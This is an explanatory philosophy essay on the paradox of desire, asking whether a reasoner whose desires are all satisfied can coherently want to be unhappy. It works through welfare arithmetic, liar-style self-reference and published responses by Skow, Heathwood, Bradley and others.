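# Would a perfectly happy reasoner want to be unhappy? A paradox about desire and self-reference

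## The puzzle and the ideas it uses

The paradox of desire is a problem in the philosophy of welfare, which studies what makes a person's life go well for that person. According to one leading theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. But some people may want to be badly off. Getting that wish would make their life go better, and under certain assumptions this leads to a contradiction. *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (Skow 2009) traces the argument in print to the philosopher Fred Feldman in 2004 and takes its name from another philosopher, Chris Heathwood.

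A close relative of this paradox concerns Mira, a reasoner who has everything she wants. She wants only a cold beer, some salty peanuts and warm weather (the examples are Skow's), and she has all three. She asks herself whether she wants to stay this way. Some arguments suggest that she would not. Suppose they persuade her, and she also comes to want to be unhappy right now. If being happy means having every desire satisfied, her new desire seems to be satisfied exactly when it is not.

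A brief web search found no statement of exactly this puzzle in print or on forums. Mira's case combines arguments that philosophers have published separately, and Skow's paradox is the nearest of them. The main difference is that Mira starts with no frustrated desires, whereas most of the desires of Skow's unhappy person are frustrated before the desire to be badly off is introduced.

### Desire and its satisfaction

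A desire is a state of mind with typical effects on what a person does, feels and thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, she finds the thought of tea pleasant, and her mind keeps returning to it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects is essential. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Other theories treat pleasure, or the judgement that the thing is good, as essential. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes wanting in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed for some reason to try to get a thing, from being genuinely attracted to it. The distinction matters for Mira because she might set about making herself unhappy without finding the prospect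 attractive.

On most theories, the object of a desire is a state of affairs. "Nora wants tea" is short for something like "Nora wants it to be the case that she drinks a cup of tea soon", so a cup that sits untouched on her desk would not satisfy the desire. A desire is satisfied if the desired state of affairs obtains and frustrated if it does not.

A desire can be satisfied without anyone feeling anything. As Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, standard versions of the theory require only that the desired state of affairs occur. Billon (2016), in *Irrationality and Happiness*, gives the case of someone who still wants to be cured of a life-threatening disease, not knowing that the cure has already worked. This person's desire is satisfied, but they may be as frightened as ever. Someone can also feel satisfied when their desire is frustrated, like a fan who hears a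 false report that her team has won. So we can't infer anything about Mira's mood from the fact that all her desires are satisfied.

Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, argue against the common principle that anyone who wants something to be true has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the situations where it is true. The puzzle relies on some principle of this kind, since otherwise Mira could be unhappy while her desire to be unhappy remained unsatisfied.

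A desire is *intrinsic* if the person wants the thing at least partly for its own sake, and *instrumental* if the person wants it only as a means to something else. Heathwood's 2014 essay shows why the distinction matters for welfare. A woman wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a ski trip, but the snow falls after she has had to cancel. Her desire is satisfied, yet it is hard to see what good this does her. Many defenders of the desire theory therefore count only intrinsic desires. On their view, if Mira wanted to be badly off merely because she thought misery would improve her poetry, satisfying or frustrating that desire would not in itself change her welfare. For this reason, Skow specifies that the desire to be badly off in the puzzle is intrinsic.

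Mira's desire for a beer is first-order, because it is about the world. Her desire to be unhappy is second-order, because it is about her own desires or how well they are satisfied. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that the ability to form second-order desires is what makes us persons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone in bed wants to yell at a drunken reveller outside, and also wants not to act on that urge. This second-order desire is probably instrumental, since yelling might get rocks thrown through the window. The encyclopedia leaves open how often second-order desires are intrinsic, and anyone who doubts that they ever are will doubt that Skow's paradox can arise.

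Desires about desires are common. Jerzak (2018), in *Paradoxical Desires*, mentions a parent who wants to give their daughter whatever she most wants for her birthday but has no idea what that is.

### Three things called happiness

The word "happiness" has at least two established meanings in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011), one body of work uses it for a state of mind and another for a life that goes well for the person living it. Writers who confuse the two can end up disagreeing only about the word. Most laypeople seem to distinguish "being happy" from "doing well", according to work by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron cited in Happier Lives Institute's *What does happiness mean?* (2025). Mira's puzzle involves both meanings and a third, and it looks different under each.

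*Felt happiness* is a pleasant state of mind. Theorists dispute whether it consists of pleasure, a broader emotional condition or a favourable view of one's life, but on all these accounts it is psychological. If Mira wants to be unhappy in this sense, she wants to feel bad, which may be strange but is not incoherent. She might get her wish, be pleased about it and cheer up, which would frustrate the wish. Even then, her desire would be satisfied first and frustrated later, not both at the same time.

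*Contentment* here means having all of one's desires satisfied. It need not involve any feeling of calm. The idea is old. Heathwood's 2014 essay quotes Thomas Aquinas speaking favourably of the definition that "the blessed man is he who has everything that he desires", although Aquinas ultimately did not adopt a true desire theory. Contentment also differs from being satisfied with one's life, since people can reasonably be satisfied with their lives while getting very little of what they want.

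Mira's puzzle is sharpest in this sense, but it arises only because she has everything else she wants. Without her beer, she would already be discontented, so her desire not to be content would be satisfied without contradiction.

*Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in. Hedonists identify it with pleasure, and objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, are good for us whether or not we want them. According to the desire-satisfaction theory, which Skow and others call preferentism, a person's welfare at a given moment is the total intensity of their satisfied intrinsic desires minus the total intensity of their frustrated ones. Someone with a satisfied desire of intensity 5 and a frustrated desire of intensity 3 has a welfare of 2.

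On this theory, a person is badly off when their welfare is below zero. This is much worse than being discontented, because someone with many satisfied desires and one small disappointment is discontented but still doing well. The puzzle about being badly off therefore affects different people from the puzzle about being discontented. If the beer, the peanuts and the weather together matter more to Mira than being badly off does, her life is going well, her desire to be badly off is frustrated, and the case is consistent. A contradiction arises only if her desire to be badly off outweighs her other desires, and only if the desire-satisfaction theory is true. Skow points out that hedonists find all such cases coherent.

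### The liar and the truth-teller

The liar sentence, "This sentence is false," is the best-known example of a sentence that seems true exactly when it is false. If it is true, then things are as it describes, so it is false. If it is false, then things are not as it describes, so it is true. PhilPapers' *Liar paradox* sets out the reasoning in both directions. Historians often credit the discovery to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) points out that self-reference cannot be the whole explanation for the paradox. "This sentence contains four words" also refers to itself, and it is merely false.

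The truth-teller is the sentence "This sentence is true." It has the opposite problem to the liar, because it has two consistent truth values rather than none. If we take it to be true, then things are as it describes, and if we take it to be false, then they are not. Neither assumption leads to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) presents a formal version of this result, in which exactly two consistent assignments exist, one for each truth value.

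Mira's question has two possible answers, which match these two sentences. Suppose that all her other desires are satisfied. If she wants *not* to be content, that desire behaves like the liar. If she wants to be content, there are two consistent possibilities. The desire may be satisfied, in which case all her desires are, and she is content. Or it may be frustrated, in which case she is not content, as its frustration requires. No fact about beer, peanuts or weather settles which is correct. So even the sensible answer, that she would like to stay as she is, leaves it unclear whether she is perfectly happy.

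A desire can refer to itself even if Mira never thinks of it as doing so. Bolander (2005) explains in *Self-reference and Logic* that self-reference is unavoidable when two conditions hold together. The first is reflection, which means that the things that refer are also among the things referred to, as when people think about their own thoughts or, in one of Bolander's examples, artificial agents represent their own beliefs. The second is universality, which means that something refers to everything in the relevant domain. A desire not to be content meets both conditions because it is one of Mira's desires and is about all of them, so it is also about itself.

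The loop can also involve two people. Jerzak imagines Mal, whose strongest desire is that Ben not get what he most wants, and Ben, whose strongest desire is that Mal get what she most wants. Either desire would be unremarkable if the other person's were different. But if Mal's desire is satisfied, Ben's is frustrated, which means Mal's is frustrated after all. If Mal's is frustrated, Ben's is satisfied, which means Mal's is satisfied.

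### Why a happy reasoner might want to be unhappy

So far, nothing explains why Mira would want to be unhappy. Three arguments lead to that conclusion, and they do not all concern the same kind of happiness.

The argument from *self-reference* does not depend on why Mira has the desire. It supposes that she has it, perhaps out of self-loathing, and then argues that the desire defeats itself. If the argument works, it challenges the theory of happiness more than Mira's state of mind, because either nobody could be in her position or happiness is not what the theory takes it to be. Wall (2012), in *A Moorean paradox of desire*, draws a weaker conclusion about a similar case. Wall compares wanting to have a frustrated desire with believing both that it is raining and that one does not believe that it is raining. What the person believes contains no obvious contradiction, but believing it is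 irrational, and Wall argues that the desire is irrational for similar reasons.

The route through *lack* does supply a motive. Billon reconstructs an argument from the nineteenth-century pessimist Arthur Schopenhauer that our desires vanish once we fulfil them, leaving us bored. If that is right, complete satisfaction removes something that felt happiness needs, so Mira has a reason to want one of her desires to go unsatisfied. Giving up contentment in order to feel better is an understandable choice. But the desire this gives her is the desire not to be content, so unless another of her desires also goes unsatisfied, she is back in the self-referential loop.

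The route through *other values* starts from the idea that Mira cares about more than happiness. In his 2007 essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether the sources of our happiness deserve to matter to us in their own right, and not only for the good feeling they give us. If Mira cares about the truth in this way, she may want to learn that a friend has deceived her, even though the news will hurt. She accepts the unhappiness in order to know the truth, but does not want it for its own sake. Caring about the truth is therefore a good reason to give up some felt happiness. It is a much weaker reason to give up contentment, because she is content only if her desires are satisfied, including her desire to know the truth.

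These routes all differ from the better-known paradox of hedonism. Dietz (2018), in *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism*, describes that paradox as the idea that making pleasure the only thing we desire for its own sake can be self-defeating. Such a person wants pleasure and pursues it badly, whereas Mira has what she wants and is wondering whether to want something else.

There are five main responses to Mira's predicament. Philosophers can deny that anyone could want to be unhappy, change how satisfaction counts towards happiness, or reject the view that happiness is getting what one wants. The other two concern whether a state like hers would last. One holds that contentment undoes itself, and the other that a reasoner able to rewrite its own desires would choose to keep its happiness.

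## How the desire to be unhappy leads to a contradiction

The argument is simplest when happiness means contentment, because whether Mira is content depends only on what she desires and what she gets. The three results below do not come from the published papers, most of which concern welfare, but each takes only a few lines to prove. The proofs assume that every desire is either satisfied or frustrated, but not both.

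### Three results about contentment

*A content reasoner does not desire to be discontented at that same moment.* Suppose Mira is content and desires to be discontented now. Since she is content, all her desires are satisfied, including this one. So she is discontented, which contradicts our assumption that she is content.

The proof shows only that Mira is not content while she wants discontent. She might still come to want it. The proof also leaves open which of her desires would then be frustrated. If she is discontented, her new desire for discontent is satisfied, even though it is the obvious candidate.

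*If a reasoner desires to be discontented and all her other desires are satisfied, she is content exactly when she is not.* Mira has her beer, her peanuts and her warm weather, and she now wants to be discontented. Suppose she is content. Then all four desires are satisfied, including the new one, so she is discontented. Suppose she is discontented. Then the new desire is satisfied along with the other three, so she is content.

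*If one of her other desires is frustrated, there is no contradiction.* Suppose the beer is warm. That makes Mira discontented, which satisfies her desire to be discontented. She then has three satisfied desires and one frustrated one.

It follows that anyone who wants to be discontented must have some other frustrated desire. It is odd that logic alone can establish this, because what Mira wants should not settle whether her beer is cold. Suppose she has a warm beer and wants to be discontented, and a waiter goes to replace the beer with a cold one. Nothing seems to prevent him from succeeding, but if he does and nothing else changes, the result is a situation that the proof rules out.

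Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, describes a person at the other extreme, whose only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied. If that desire is satisfied, then one of his desires is satisfied, so he has not got what he wanted. If it is frustrated, then none of his desires is satisfied, which is what he wanted. Heathwood considers the reply that nobody can have just one desire. This would not help Mira, who has four, and it would help Heathwood's person only if at least one of his additional desires were satisfied. Wanting complete frustration is paradoxical when all of a person's other desires are frustrated, whereas wanting *some* frustration is paradoxical when all the others are satisfied.

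### From a counterexample to a paradox

Philosophers discussed the desire to be badly off as a counterexample to the desire-satisfaction theory before anyone pointed out in print that the desire leads to a contradiction. In a case that Heathwood takes from Richard Kraut (1994), a man who feels guilty about past crimes punishes himself by taking an arduous, boring and insignificant job. The job makes him miserable, as he hoped, but getting what he wanted hardly seems good for him.

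Heathwood replies that the theory handles this case correctly. The man's days are full of frustrated desires, since being bored involves wanting to be doing something else. Satisfying his desire to be badly off adds to his well-being, but the frustrations outweigh it, so he is badly off overall.

The problem arises when the desire to be badly off is stronger than all the person's frustrated desires combined. Fred Feldman raised it in a 2004 book on pleasure and the good life. Heathwood, who credits Feldman and Kris McDaniel with pointing it out to him, gave a numerical example the following year. Two frustrated desires, each of intensity 3, give a person a welfare of −6. If he also wants his welfare to be negative, with intensity 10, then satisfying that desire would raise his welfare to 4, which is not negative. Skow, who uses the same figures, remarks that the problem should perhaps be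 called Feldman's Paradox.

The first full paper on the subject was Bradley's *A paradox for some theories of welfare* (2007). *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* (Davies 2023) still quotes its main example in full. The example concerns Epimenides, who shares his name with the Cretan who supposedly called all Cretans liars. He has two desires. He wants an apple, with intensity 5, and does not get one. He also wants his life to go badly for him, with intensity 10.

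- Suppose his desire for a bad life is satisfied. The missing apple counts for −5 and the satisfied desire for +10, so his life has a value of +5. It goes well, so the desire is frustrated.
- Suppose the desire is frustrated. The missing apple counts for −5 and the frustrated desire for −10, so his life has a value of −15. It goes badly, so the desire is satisfied.

Bradley gives Epimenides only two desires to keep the arithmetic simple. Epimenides could have thousands, as long as the others roughly balanced out. He also doesn't need to have heard of the desire-satisfaction theory, or to think of his wish as being about his desires. If the theory is true, his life goes badly exactly when his frustrated desires outweigh his satisfied ones, whether he knows it or not.

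Skow compares the problem to negative feedback. In a case like this, a welfare of zero or more frustrates the desire to be badly off, which lowers welfare below zero. Negative welfare then satisfies the desire, which raises welfare again, so no level of welfare is stable.

### How happy or unhappy the person must already be

Bradley notes that the contradiction arises only if the person's life is close to the threshold between good and bad. How close it must be depends on how strongly the person wants to be badly off. The exact condition follows from the definition of welfare. The derivation below and the comparisons that use it do not come from published work.

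Let *d* be the intensity of the person's desire to be badly off, which is satisfied if their welfare is below zero. Let *b* be the balance of all their other desires, meaning the total intensity of the satisfied ones minus that of the frustrated ones.

- If the desire is satisfied, their welfare is *b* + *d*. This is below zero only if *b* is below −*d*.
- If the desire is frustrated, their welfare is *b* − *d*. This is zero or more only if *b* is at least *d*.

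So if *b* is at least −*d* and below *d*, the desire can be neither satisfied nor frustrated, which is a contradiction. Outside that range there is no contradiction, because a person below it is unhappy even if the desire is satisfied, and a person above it is not unhappy even if the desire is frustrated.

| Case | *b* | *d* | Welfare if the desire is satisfied | Welfare if it is frustrated | Result |
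|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The miserable job (figures invented) | −30 | 10 | −20 | −40 | Satisfied |
| Heathwood and Skow: two or more frustrations | −6 | 10 | 4 | −16 | Contradiction |
| Bradley: Epimenides | −5 | 10 | 5 | −15 | Contradiction |
| Heathwood: no other desires | 0 | 10 (any figure works) | 10 | −10 | Contradiction |
| Skow: eating peanuts | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 | Frustrated |
| The same, with less appetite | 9 | 10 | 19 | −1 | Contradiction |

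The last two rows come from a case in which a man wants salty peanuts with intensity 20 and wants to be badly off with intensity 10. He has tried and failed to resist the peanuts, so he is eating them. His welfare is 10, so his desire to be badly off is frustrated. As he eats, his desire for peanuts weakens. When it reaches 10, his welfare is zero and the case is still consistent. Skow points out that if his desire for peanuts then drops even slightly, the case becomes contradictory.

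A very happy reasoner can therefore want to be badly off and fail to be, although the frustrated desire lowers her welfare. If Mira's beer, peanuts and weather together contribute 20 to her welfare, a frustrated desire of intensity 10 halves it. But wanting to be discontented remains paradoxical however many satisfied desires Mira has.

The range that counts as "close to the threshold" can be wide, though. Its width is twice *d*, so a mild desire to be badly off leads to a contradiction only in lives that are nearly neutral, while an overwhelming one leads to a contradiction in almost any life.

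The same arithmetic applies when we count desires instead of weighing them. In *This Desire Is Thwarted*, a blog post written while the paradox was new, Chappell (2005) imagines Nasty Adolf, who wants more of the world's desires to be thwarted than fulfilled. All other desires are evenly split, so his own determines which group is larger. If his desire is fulfilled, fulfilled desires are in the majority, so it is thwarted. If it is thwarted, thwarted desires are in the majority, so it is fulfilled. The contradiction also arises if thwarted desires are ahead by one before we count Adolf's. Fulfilling his desire would then produce a tie, which would thwart it, and thwarting it would put thwarted desires ahead by two, which would fulfill it.

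The opposite desire also causes a problem. Suppose Epimenides has a twin who also goes without an apple, but who wants his life to go *well*, with intensity 10. If that desire is satisfied, his life has a value of +5, so it goes well. If it is frustrated, his life has a value of −15, so it goes badly. Both answers are consistent, and the theory doesn't determine which is right. The truth-teller has the same problem, but here the two answers differ by 20 points of welfare. This may be a more serious problem in practice than the paradox, because wanting one's life to go well is much more common than wanting it to go badly.

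These results also depend on the assumption that frustrated desires are bad for us. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, compares this assumption, the Frustration View, with the Aversion View, on which only getting things we are averse to is bad for us. He argues that the Frustration View is more plausible than its critics think. On the Aversion View, Epimenides' case is consistent. Going without an apple isn't bad for him unless he is averse to going without it, and the same is true of failing to have a bad life. His welfare is zero, so he is not badly off, and his desire is frustrated. But we can restore the contradiction by giving him a toothache to which he is averse with intensity 5. If his desire to be badly off is frustrated, his welfare is −5, so he is badly off. If it is satisfied, his welfare is +5, so he is not. On the Aversion View, then, the contradiction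 still arises, but only in a smaller range, for values of *b* from −*d* up to but not including zero.

### Whether the theory of welfare is to blame

Skow presents the paradox as an argument with two premises. The first is that someone could have the desires in the example. The second is that if the desire-satisfaction theory is true, nobody could have them. If both premises are right, the theory is false. A defender of the theory can deny the first premise or, as Skow does, reject the second by letting satisfaction come in degrees.

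Heathwood thinks it is a mistake to blame the theory. If someone wants, with intensity 10, to have more frustration than satisfaction overall, and has 6 units of frustration from other sources, the same contradiction follows, even though the case does not involve welfare. Heathwood therefore calls such cases "everyone's paradoxes". Whatever solves them should also solve the welfare version, which is only a variant.

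Bradley disagrees. Suppose the solution is that in some circumstances nobody can want their desires to be mostly frustrated. A desire theorist then has to add that in those circumstances nobody can want their life to go badly. But wanting your life to go badly is a different wish, and it seems coherent unless we already accept the theory. This is a further disadvantage of the theory, though Bradley does not claim that it refutes the theory, since enough other advantages might outweigh it. He also argues that several rival theories of welfare face similar paradoxes.

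Bradley seems right about welfare. Unlike a desire theorist, a hedonist can say that Epimenides wants a bad life and may well get one. But Heathwood's point holds for contentment, because the proof about Mira used no theory of what is good for her. Even if hedonists deny that contentment is happiness, they still have to explain what happens when a person with no other frustrated desires wants one of their desires to be frustrated.

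Bradley's example of Jeff suggests that the desire theorist cannot escape the contradiction by insisting that nobody wants a bad life for its own sake. Jeff has done terrible things, and his sense of justice leads him to want his life to go badly. This desire is instrumental, so on most versions of the desire theory it does not affect his welfare. But his desire for justice is intrinsic. If justice requires that his life go badly, then a bad life satisfies that desire and makes his life better. With suitable numbers, the contradiction returns.

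### Unhappy now or unhappy next

The proofs depend on Mira wanting to be unhappy right now. If she instead wanted to be unhappy in a minute, she could get her wish by pouring her beer on the ground. A minute later, she would be unhappy because she wanted a beer and didn't have one.

Suppose she leaves the beer alone, and every day she wants to be discontented the next day. If her other desires are always satisfied, she is content today exactly when she is discontented tomorrow. This is consistent, and her days alternate. She might be content on Monday, discontented on Tuesday and content on Wednesday, or the other way round.

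If she goes on like this forever, nothing determines which pattern is correct, but if she eventually stops, her state on the last day determines her state on every earlier day. Suppose she gives up the habit on Saturday and has everything she wants that day. She is then content on Saturday, so Friday's desire was frustrated and she was discontented on Friday. That means she was content on Thursday, and so on back to the first day. Whether she is content today therefore depends on when she will stop wanting to be discontented.

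A delay does not always prevent a contradiction. Bradley imagines a person who lives for two days and has one desire each day. On Tuesday they want their life not to go well on Wednesday. On Wednesday they want it to have gone well on Tuesday.

- Suppose Tuesday's desire is satisfied. Then Tuesday goes well and Wednesday does not. Since Wednesday does not go well, Wednesday's desire is frustrated, so Tuesday did not go well.
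- Suppose Tuesday's desire is frustrated. Then Tuesday does not go well, and Wednesday does. Since Wednesday goes well, Wednesday's desire is satisfied, so Tuesday went well.

Neither desire is about the person's whole life or the day on which they have it. Bradley uses the example to show that excluding desires about one's life as a whole is not enough to avoid the paradox. The case differs from Mira's alternating days because Wednesday's desire is about Tuesday, which completes a loop.

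A contradiction can arise even without a loop, if life is endless. Suppose that Mira lives forever, that her other desires are always satisfied, and that each day she wants never to be content on any later day. If she is content on some day, she is not content on any later day. But then she also has everything she wants on the following day, since she is not content on any day after it. So she is content on that day, which is a contradiction. She is therefore never content. But then today's desire is satisfied, along with all her others, so she is content today, which is again a contradiction. The philosopher Stephen Yablo found this pattern in an endless list of sentences, each of which reads "All the later sentences are untrue."

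All these cases assume that a desire held on one day can be satisfied by what happens on another. Skow allows this for simplicity. If he wants chocolate cake on his next birthday and will in fact get it, his desire counts as satisfied now, even if he will no longer want cake by then. Heathwood's 2005 paper requires that a person get the thing while still wanting it. On this view, someone who wants fame today and becomes famous tomorrow, when they no longer care, has not had that desire satisfied.

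Heathwood's rule removes the contradiction from Bradley's two-day life, because neither desire exists on the day it concerns. Both desires are unsatisfied, and both days go badly. The rule also ends Mira's alternation. By Tuesday she has replaced the desire to be discontented on Tuesday with one about Wednesday, so none of these desires is satisfied, and she is discontented every day. But the rule doesn't remove the contradiction from a desire to be unhappy now, because she has that desire at the moment it concerns.

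### Two people

The case of Mal and Ben makes it harder to blame the paradox on how unusual it is to want to be unhappy. Jerzak reduces the contradiction in their case to a short proof. Let *m* stand for "Mal gets what she most wants" and *n* for "Ben gets what he most wants".

1. Mal most wants *n* to be false, so *m* is true if and only if *n* is false.
2. Ben most wants *m* to be true, so *n* is true if and only if *m* is true.
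3. So *n* is true if and only if *n* is false.

The contradiction in Mal and Ben's case concerns which of them gets what they want. This differs from the common problem of having conflicting desires, like wanting a third glass of wine and also wanting to avoid a hangover.

Pruss (2009) had already described a pair with the same structure, Malefa and Bonnie, in the blog post *The liar paradox and desire*. He introduced them because he thought one might doubt whether anyone could want to have no satisfied desires, whereas there is nothing absurd about having desires about someone else's desires. He lists three assumptions behind the contradiction: that the two people can have these desires together, that a desire is satisfied if and only if its object obtains, and that classical logic is correct.

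Grant and Phillips-Brown reject a principle close to the second of these, and some cases make such doubts reasonable. Jerzak imagines John, who wants a beer, drinks a poisoned one and dies. John drank a beer, but arguably he did not get what he wanted. Jerzak responds by applying the principle only to a person's strongest desire, the one whose satisfaction would guarantee that of all the others. If John would have complained about the poison, then he most wanted a beer that was safe to drink.

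Mira might similarly object that she wanted to be discontented because of a real disappointment, not a logical tangle. But then she wants one of her other desires to be frustrated. She has the beer, the peanuts and the weather she wanted, so her desire for disappointment is frustrated and there is no paradox. The contradiction arises only if any discontent at all would satisfy her.

Two people can also produce a paradox about welfare under the desire-satisfaction theory. Skow describes A, whose only intrinsic desire is that B be well off, and B, whose only intrinsic desire is that A be badly off. If A's desire is satisfied, A is well off. But B is then well off too, so B's desire must be satisfied, which means A is badly off. If A's desire is frustrated, A is badly off. But B is then not well off, so B's desire must be frustrated, which means A is not badly off.

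Two enemies can each want the other not to be content without contradiction. If each has everything else they want, one is content and the other is not, although nothing settles which is which. But if three such people form a circle, each wanting the next not to be content, there is a contradiction. If the first is content, the second is not, so the third is, so the first is not. If the first is not content, the second is, so the third is not, so the first is. In general, a circle of this kind is contradictory when it contains an odd number of hostile desires. Mira is a circle of one, and Mal and Ben are a circle of two in which only Mal is hostile.

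Mira could be caught in the paradox without wanting to be unhappy. Suppose she has her beer, her peanuts and her warm weather, and her only other desire is that her neighbour be content. Her neighbour cannot stand her, and his only unmet desire, if he has one, is that she not be content. Mira is then content exactly when he is, which is exactly when she is not.

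## The view that no one can have this desire

Each of these contradictions depends on the assumption that someone has a certain desire. The most direct response is to reject that assumption. Mira may say she wants to be discontented, and may even pour her beer on the ground, but on this view she does not have the desire that leads to the contradiction.

Philosophers resolve some other paradoxes by denying that the thing described can exist. Imagine a villager who works as a barber and shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves. He would shave himself if and only if he didn't, so we conclude that there is no such barber. Heathwood (2005) suggests, only as one possible answer, that the paradox about desire may similarly show that nobody can want none of his desires to be satisfied, although it certainly seems that someone could. If this answer is correct, desire theorists can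 use it too, since Heathwood regards the paradox about being badly off as a variant of this one.

A theorem that the logician Arthur Prior published in 1961 supports the denial. Williamson, in *Reply to Bacon, Hawthorne, and Uzquiano*, states it as follows, where Q can be any phrase that turns one sentence into another:

Q∀p(Qp → ¬p) → ∃p(Qp & p) & ∃p(Qp & ¬p)

If Q means "he wants it to be the case that", the theorem is about a man who wants none of his desires to be satisfied, and its proof is short.

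1. Suppose his wish comes true. Then none of his desires is satisfied. But the wish is one of his desires, and it is satisfied, so it cannot come true.
2. Since it does not come true, at least one of his desires is satisfied.
3. The wish itself is a desire of his that is frustrated.

So he has at least two desires, and it is logically impossible for a man's *only* desire to be that none of his desires be satisfied. Williamson calls results of this kind disturbing but accepts that they follow in the sort of logic he defends.

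The proof does not explain what stops anyone from having just this one desire. We can accept that there is no such barber because we had no reason to expect one. But people seem able to want almost anything, so anyone who denies that they can want this needs an account of desire that explains why they can't.

### A desire as a division of possible worlds

Skow offers such an account in support of the denial, although he ends up rejecting it. It comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds a version of the view that desires are dispositions to act. On this account, a desire divides possible worlds (complete ways things could be) into wanted and unwanted ones. If Nora wants tea, the wanted worlds are those where she soon drinks some. She makes a cup because she thinks it will put her in a wanted world.

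Someone who supposedly wants this very desire not to be satisfied cannot sort the worlds in which he has it into wanted and unwanted ones. If we put such a world among the wanted ones, the desire is satisfied in that world, which is not what he wants, so the world belongs among the unwanted ones. But if we move it there, the desire is frustrated, which is what he wants, so we have to move it back. If having a desire means being guided by such a division, he has nothing to guide him.

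For Mira, the sorting fails for fewer worlds. Worlds where her beer is warm count as wanted, since she is discontented in all of them. The only worlds that cannot be sorted as either wanted or unwanted are those in which she wants to be discontented and has everything else she wants. The desire to be badly off causes similar trouble if the desire-satisfaction theory is true. A hedonist avoids this problem, because how much pleasure and pain a world contains for someone does not depend on whether we sort it as wanted or unwanted.

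People can be wrong about what they want. Skow imagines a man who paid a hypnotist a lot of money to implant the paradoxical desire and is convinced that it worked. The man's conviction does not show that he has the desire.

But someone who sets out to make himself worse off must want something. According to Skow, what he wants depends on the details, but some other desire will always fit his behaviour and beliefs. If everything he does frustrates one of his first-order desires, perhaps he wants none of those desires to be satisfied. Or he may hold a mistaken theory of welfare. If he thinks knowledge is good for people whether or not they want it, and therefore avoids learning anything, then he wants to be ignorant.

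This works well for Mira. When she pours away her beer, we can say that she wants one of her *first-order* desires to be frustrated. While she still has the beer, the peanuts and the weather, that desire is frustrated, so she is discontented and there is no contradiction. Her desire differs from the paradoxical one only in that discontent arising solely from a frustrated higher-order desire would not satisfy it. It is hard to think of anything she could do that would show she had the paradoxical desire instead. If desires are dispositions to act, that is a good reason to think she doesn't have it.

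Psychological egoism, the view that the only thing anyone wants for its own sake is that their own life go well, would also rule out this desire. Skow does not believe it, and it would be awkward for a desire theorist to rely on, because if everyone's only intrinsic desire were to be well off, everyone would be like the truth-teller, and nothing would settle whether they were well off.

### Allowing the desire but not counting it

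A milder response is that people can want to be badly off, but satisfying or frustrating this desire makes no difference to their welfare. Epimenides then has a welfare of −5 because he doesn't get the apple. His life goes badly, as he wanted, and the case is consistent. This response needs a good reason to ignore the desire. Bradley examines several and finds none convincing.

One proposal is to count only first-order desires. Bradley objects with the example of a smoker who wants to be rid of her desire to smoke. If she loses it, a desire theorist should say that getting her wish has made her life better. One could reply that she benefits only because she has fewer frustrated cravings. That reply is less convincing in his other example, in which a woman reads a lot of the Greek philosopher Epicurus, rids herself of most of her first-order desires, then regrets this and wants some of them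 back. If they return, she has got what she wanted, even though she may at first have several new frustrations. Ignoring such satisfactions just to avoid a paradox would be ad hoc.

The proposal also may not exclude the right desires. Bradley points out that if Epimenides has never accepted the desire-satisfaction theory, wanting his life to go badly may not amount to wanting his desires to be frustrated. The proposal also does not obviously cover Skow's two-person case, in which A wants B to be well off and B wants A to be badly off. Skow defines first-order desires as those that are about neither one's own desires nor one's own welfare, so both of these desires count as first-order. We could exclude desires about anybody's welfare, but then parents who want their children to thrive would gain nothing from having that desire satisfied.

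Another proposal excludes desires about one's life as a whole. It draws on Bertrand Russell's principle that whatever involves all of a collection cannot belong to it. Bradley responds with the example of the two-day life. A theorist could avoid that example by also adopting Heathwood's rule that people must still want a thing when they get it. This would not resolve Skow's version of the paradox, in which a person wants to be badly off at one particular moment.

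A theorist might instead count only desires for things that are worth wanting. This requires an account of what is worth wanting that implies a bad life never is. Bradley doubts that a plausible account would imply this. Jeff, the wrongdoer with a sense of justice, may reflect on what he has done and want his life to go badly. We might think better of him for this than if he went on wanting a pleasant life. We might even think he ought to want a bad life, although it is not in his interest.

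Heathwood argues that the worth of what we want doesn't affect how well off we are. He imagines sitting in a dentist's waiting room, enjoying the Muzak, while his twin listens to a Mozart piano concerto on headphones. Their desires to hear their own music are equally strong. Mozart may be more worthy of desire, but it is hard to see why this would make the twin better off. The twin's life may be better in some other respect, such as aesthetic virtue.

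The last of these proposals counts only idealised desires, roughly the ones a person would have if they were thinking clearly and knew all the relevant facts. Skow notes that this version is probably more popular than the version that counts actual desires. He adds that it seems to avoid the paradox, since someone who thought clearly might not want to be badly off. But Jeff wants to be badly off because he has thought about what he did, and learning more about his victims might strengthen the desire.

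The usual reason for idealising desires is also weaker than it looks. Suppose you are thirsty and want to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. Satisfying this desire seems bad for you, so perhaps only the desires you would have if you knew about the pollution should count. Heathwood replies that quenching your thirst is good for you in itself, and that drinking is a mistake because the water will make you ill, which will frustrate many of your other desires. The theory can therefore explain the case without idealising desires.

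### Two recent restrictions

Philosophers have since proposed other limits on which desires count. They did not design these limits to solve the paradox, so it is harder to call them ad hoc.

In his 2019 paper, Heathwood counts only desires for things that genuinely attract us. In one of his examples, a man gives up smoking and has constant cravings for a month. At every moment he gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is not to smoke. Yet he is miserable, because smoking appeals to him and abstaining does not. The same distinction would exclude many desires to be badly off. Heathwood quotes Richard Kraut's remark that someone who chooses to punish himself doesn't, in any ordinary sense, want to. If such a person takes a miserable job that doesn't appeal to him at all, his desire to suffer does not count.

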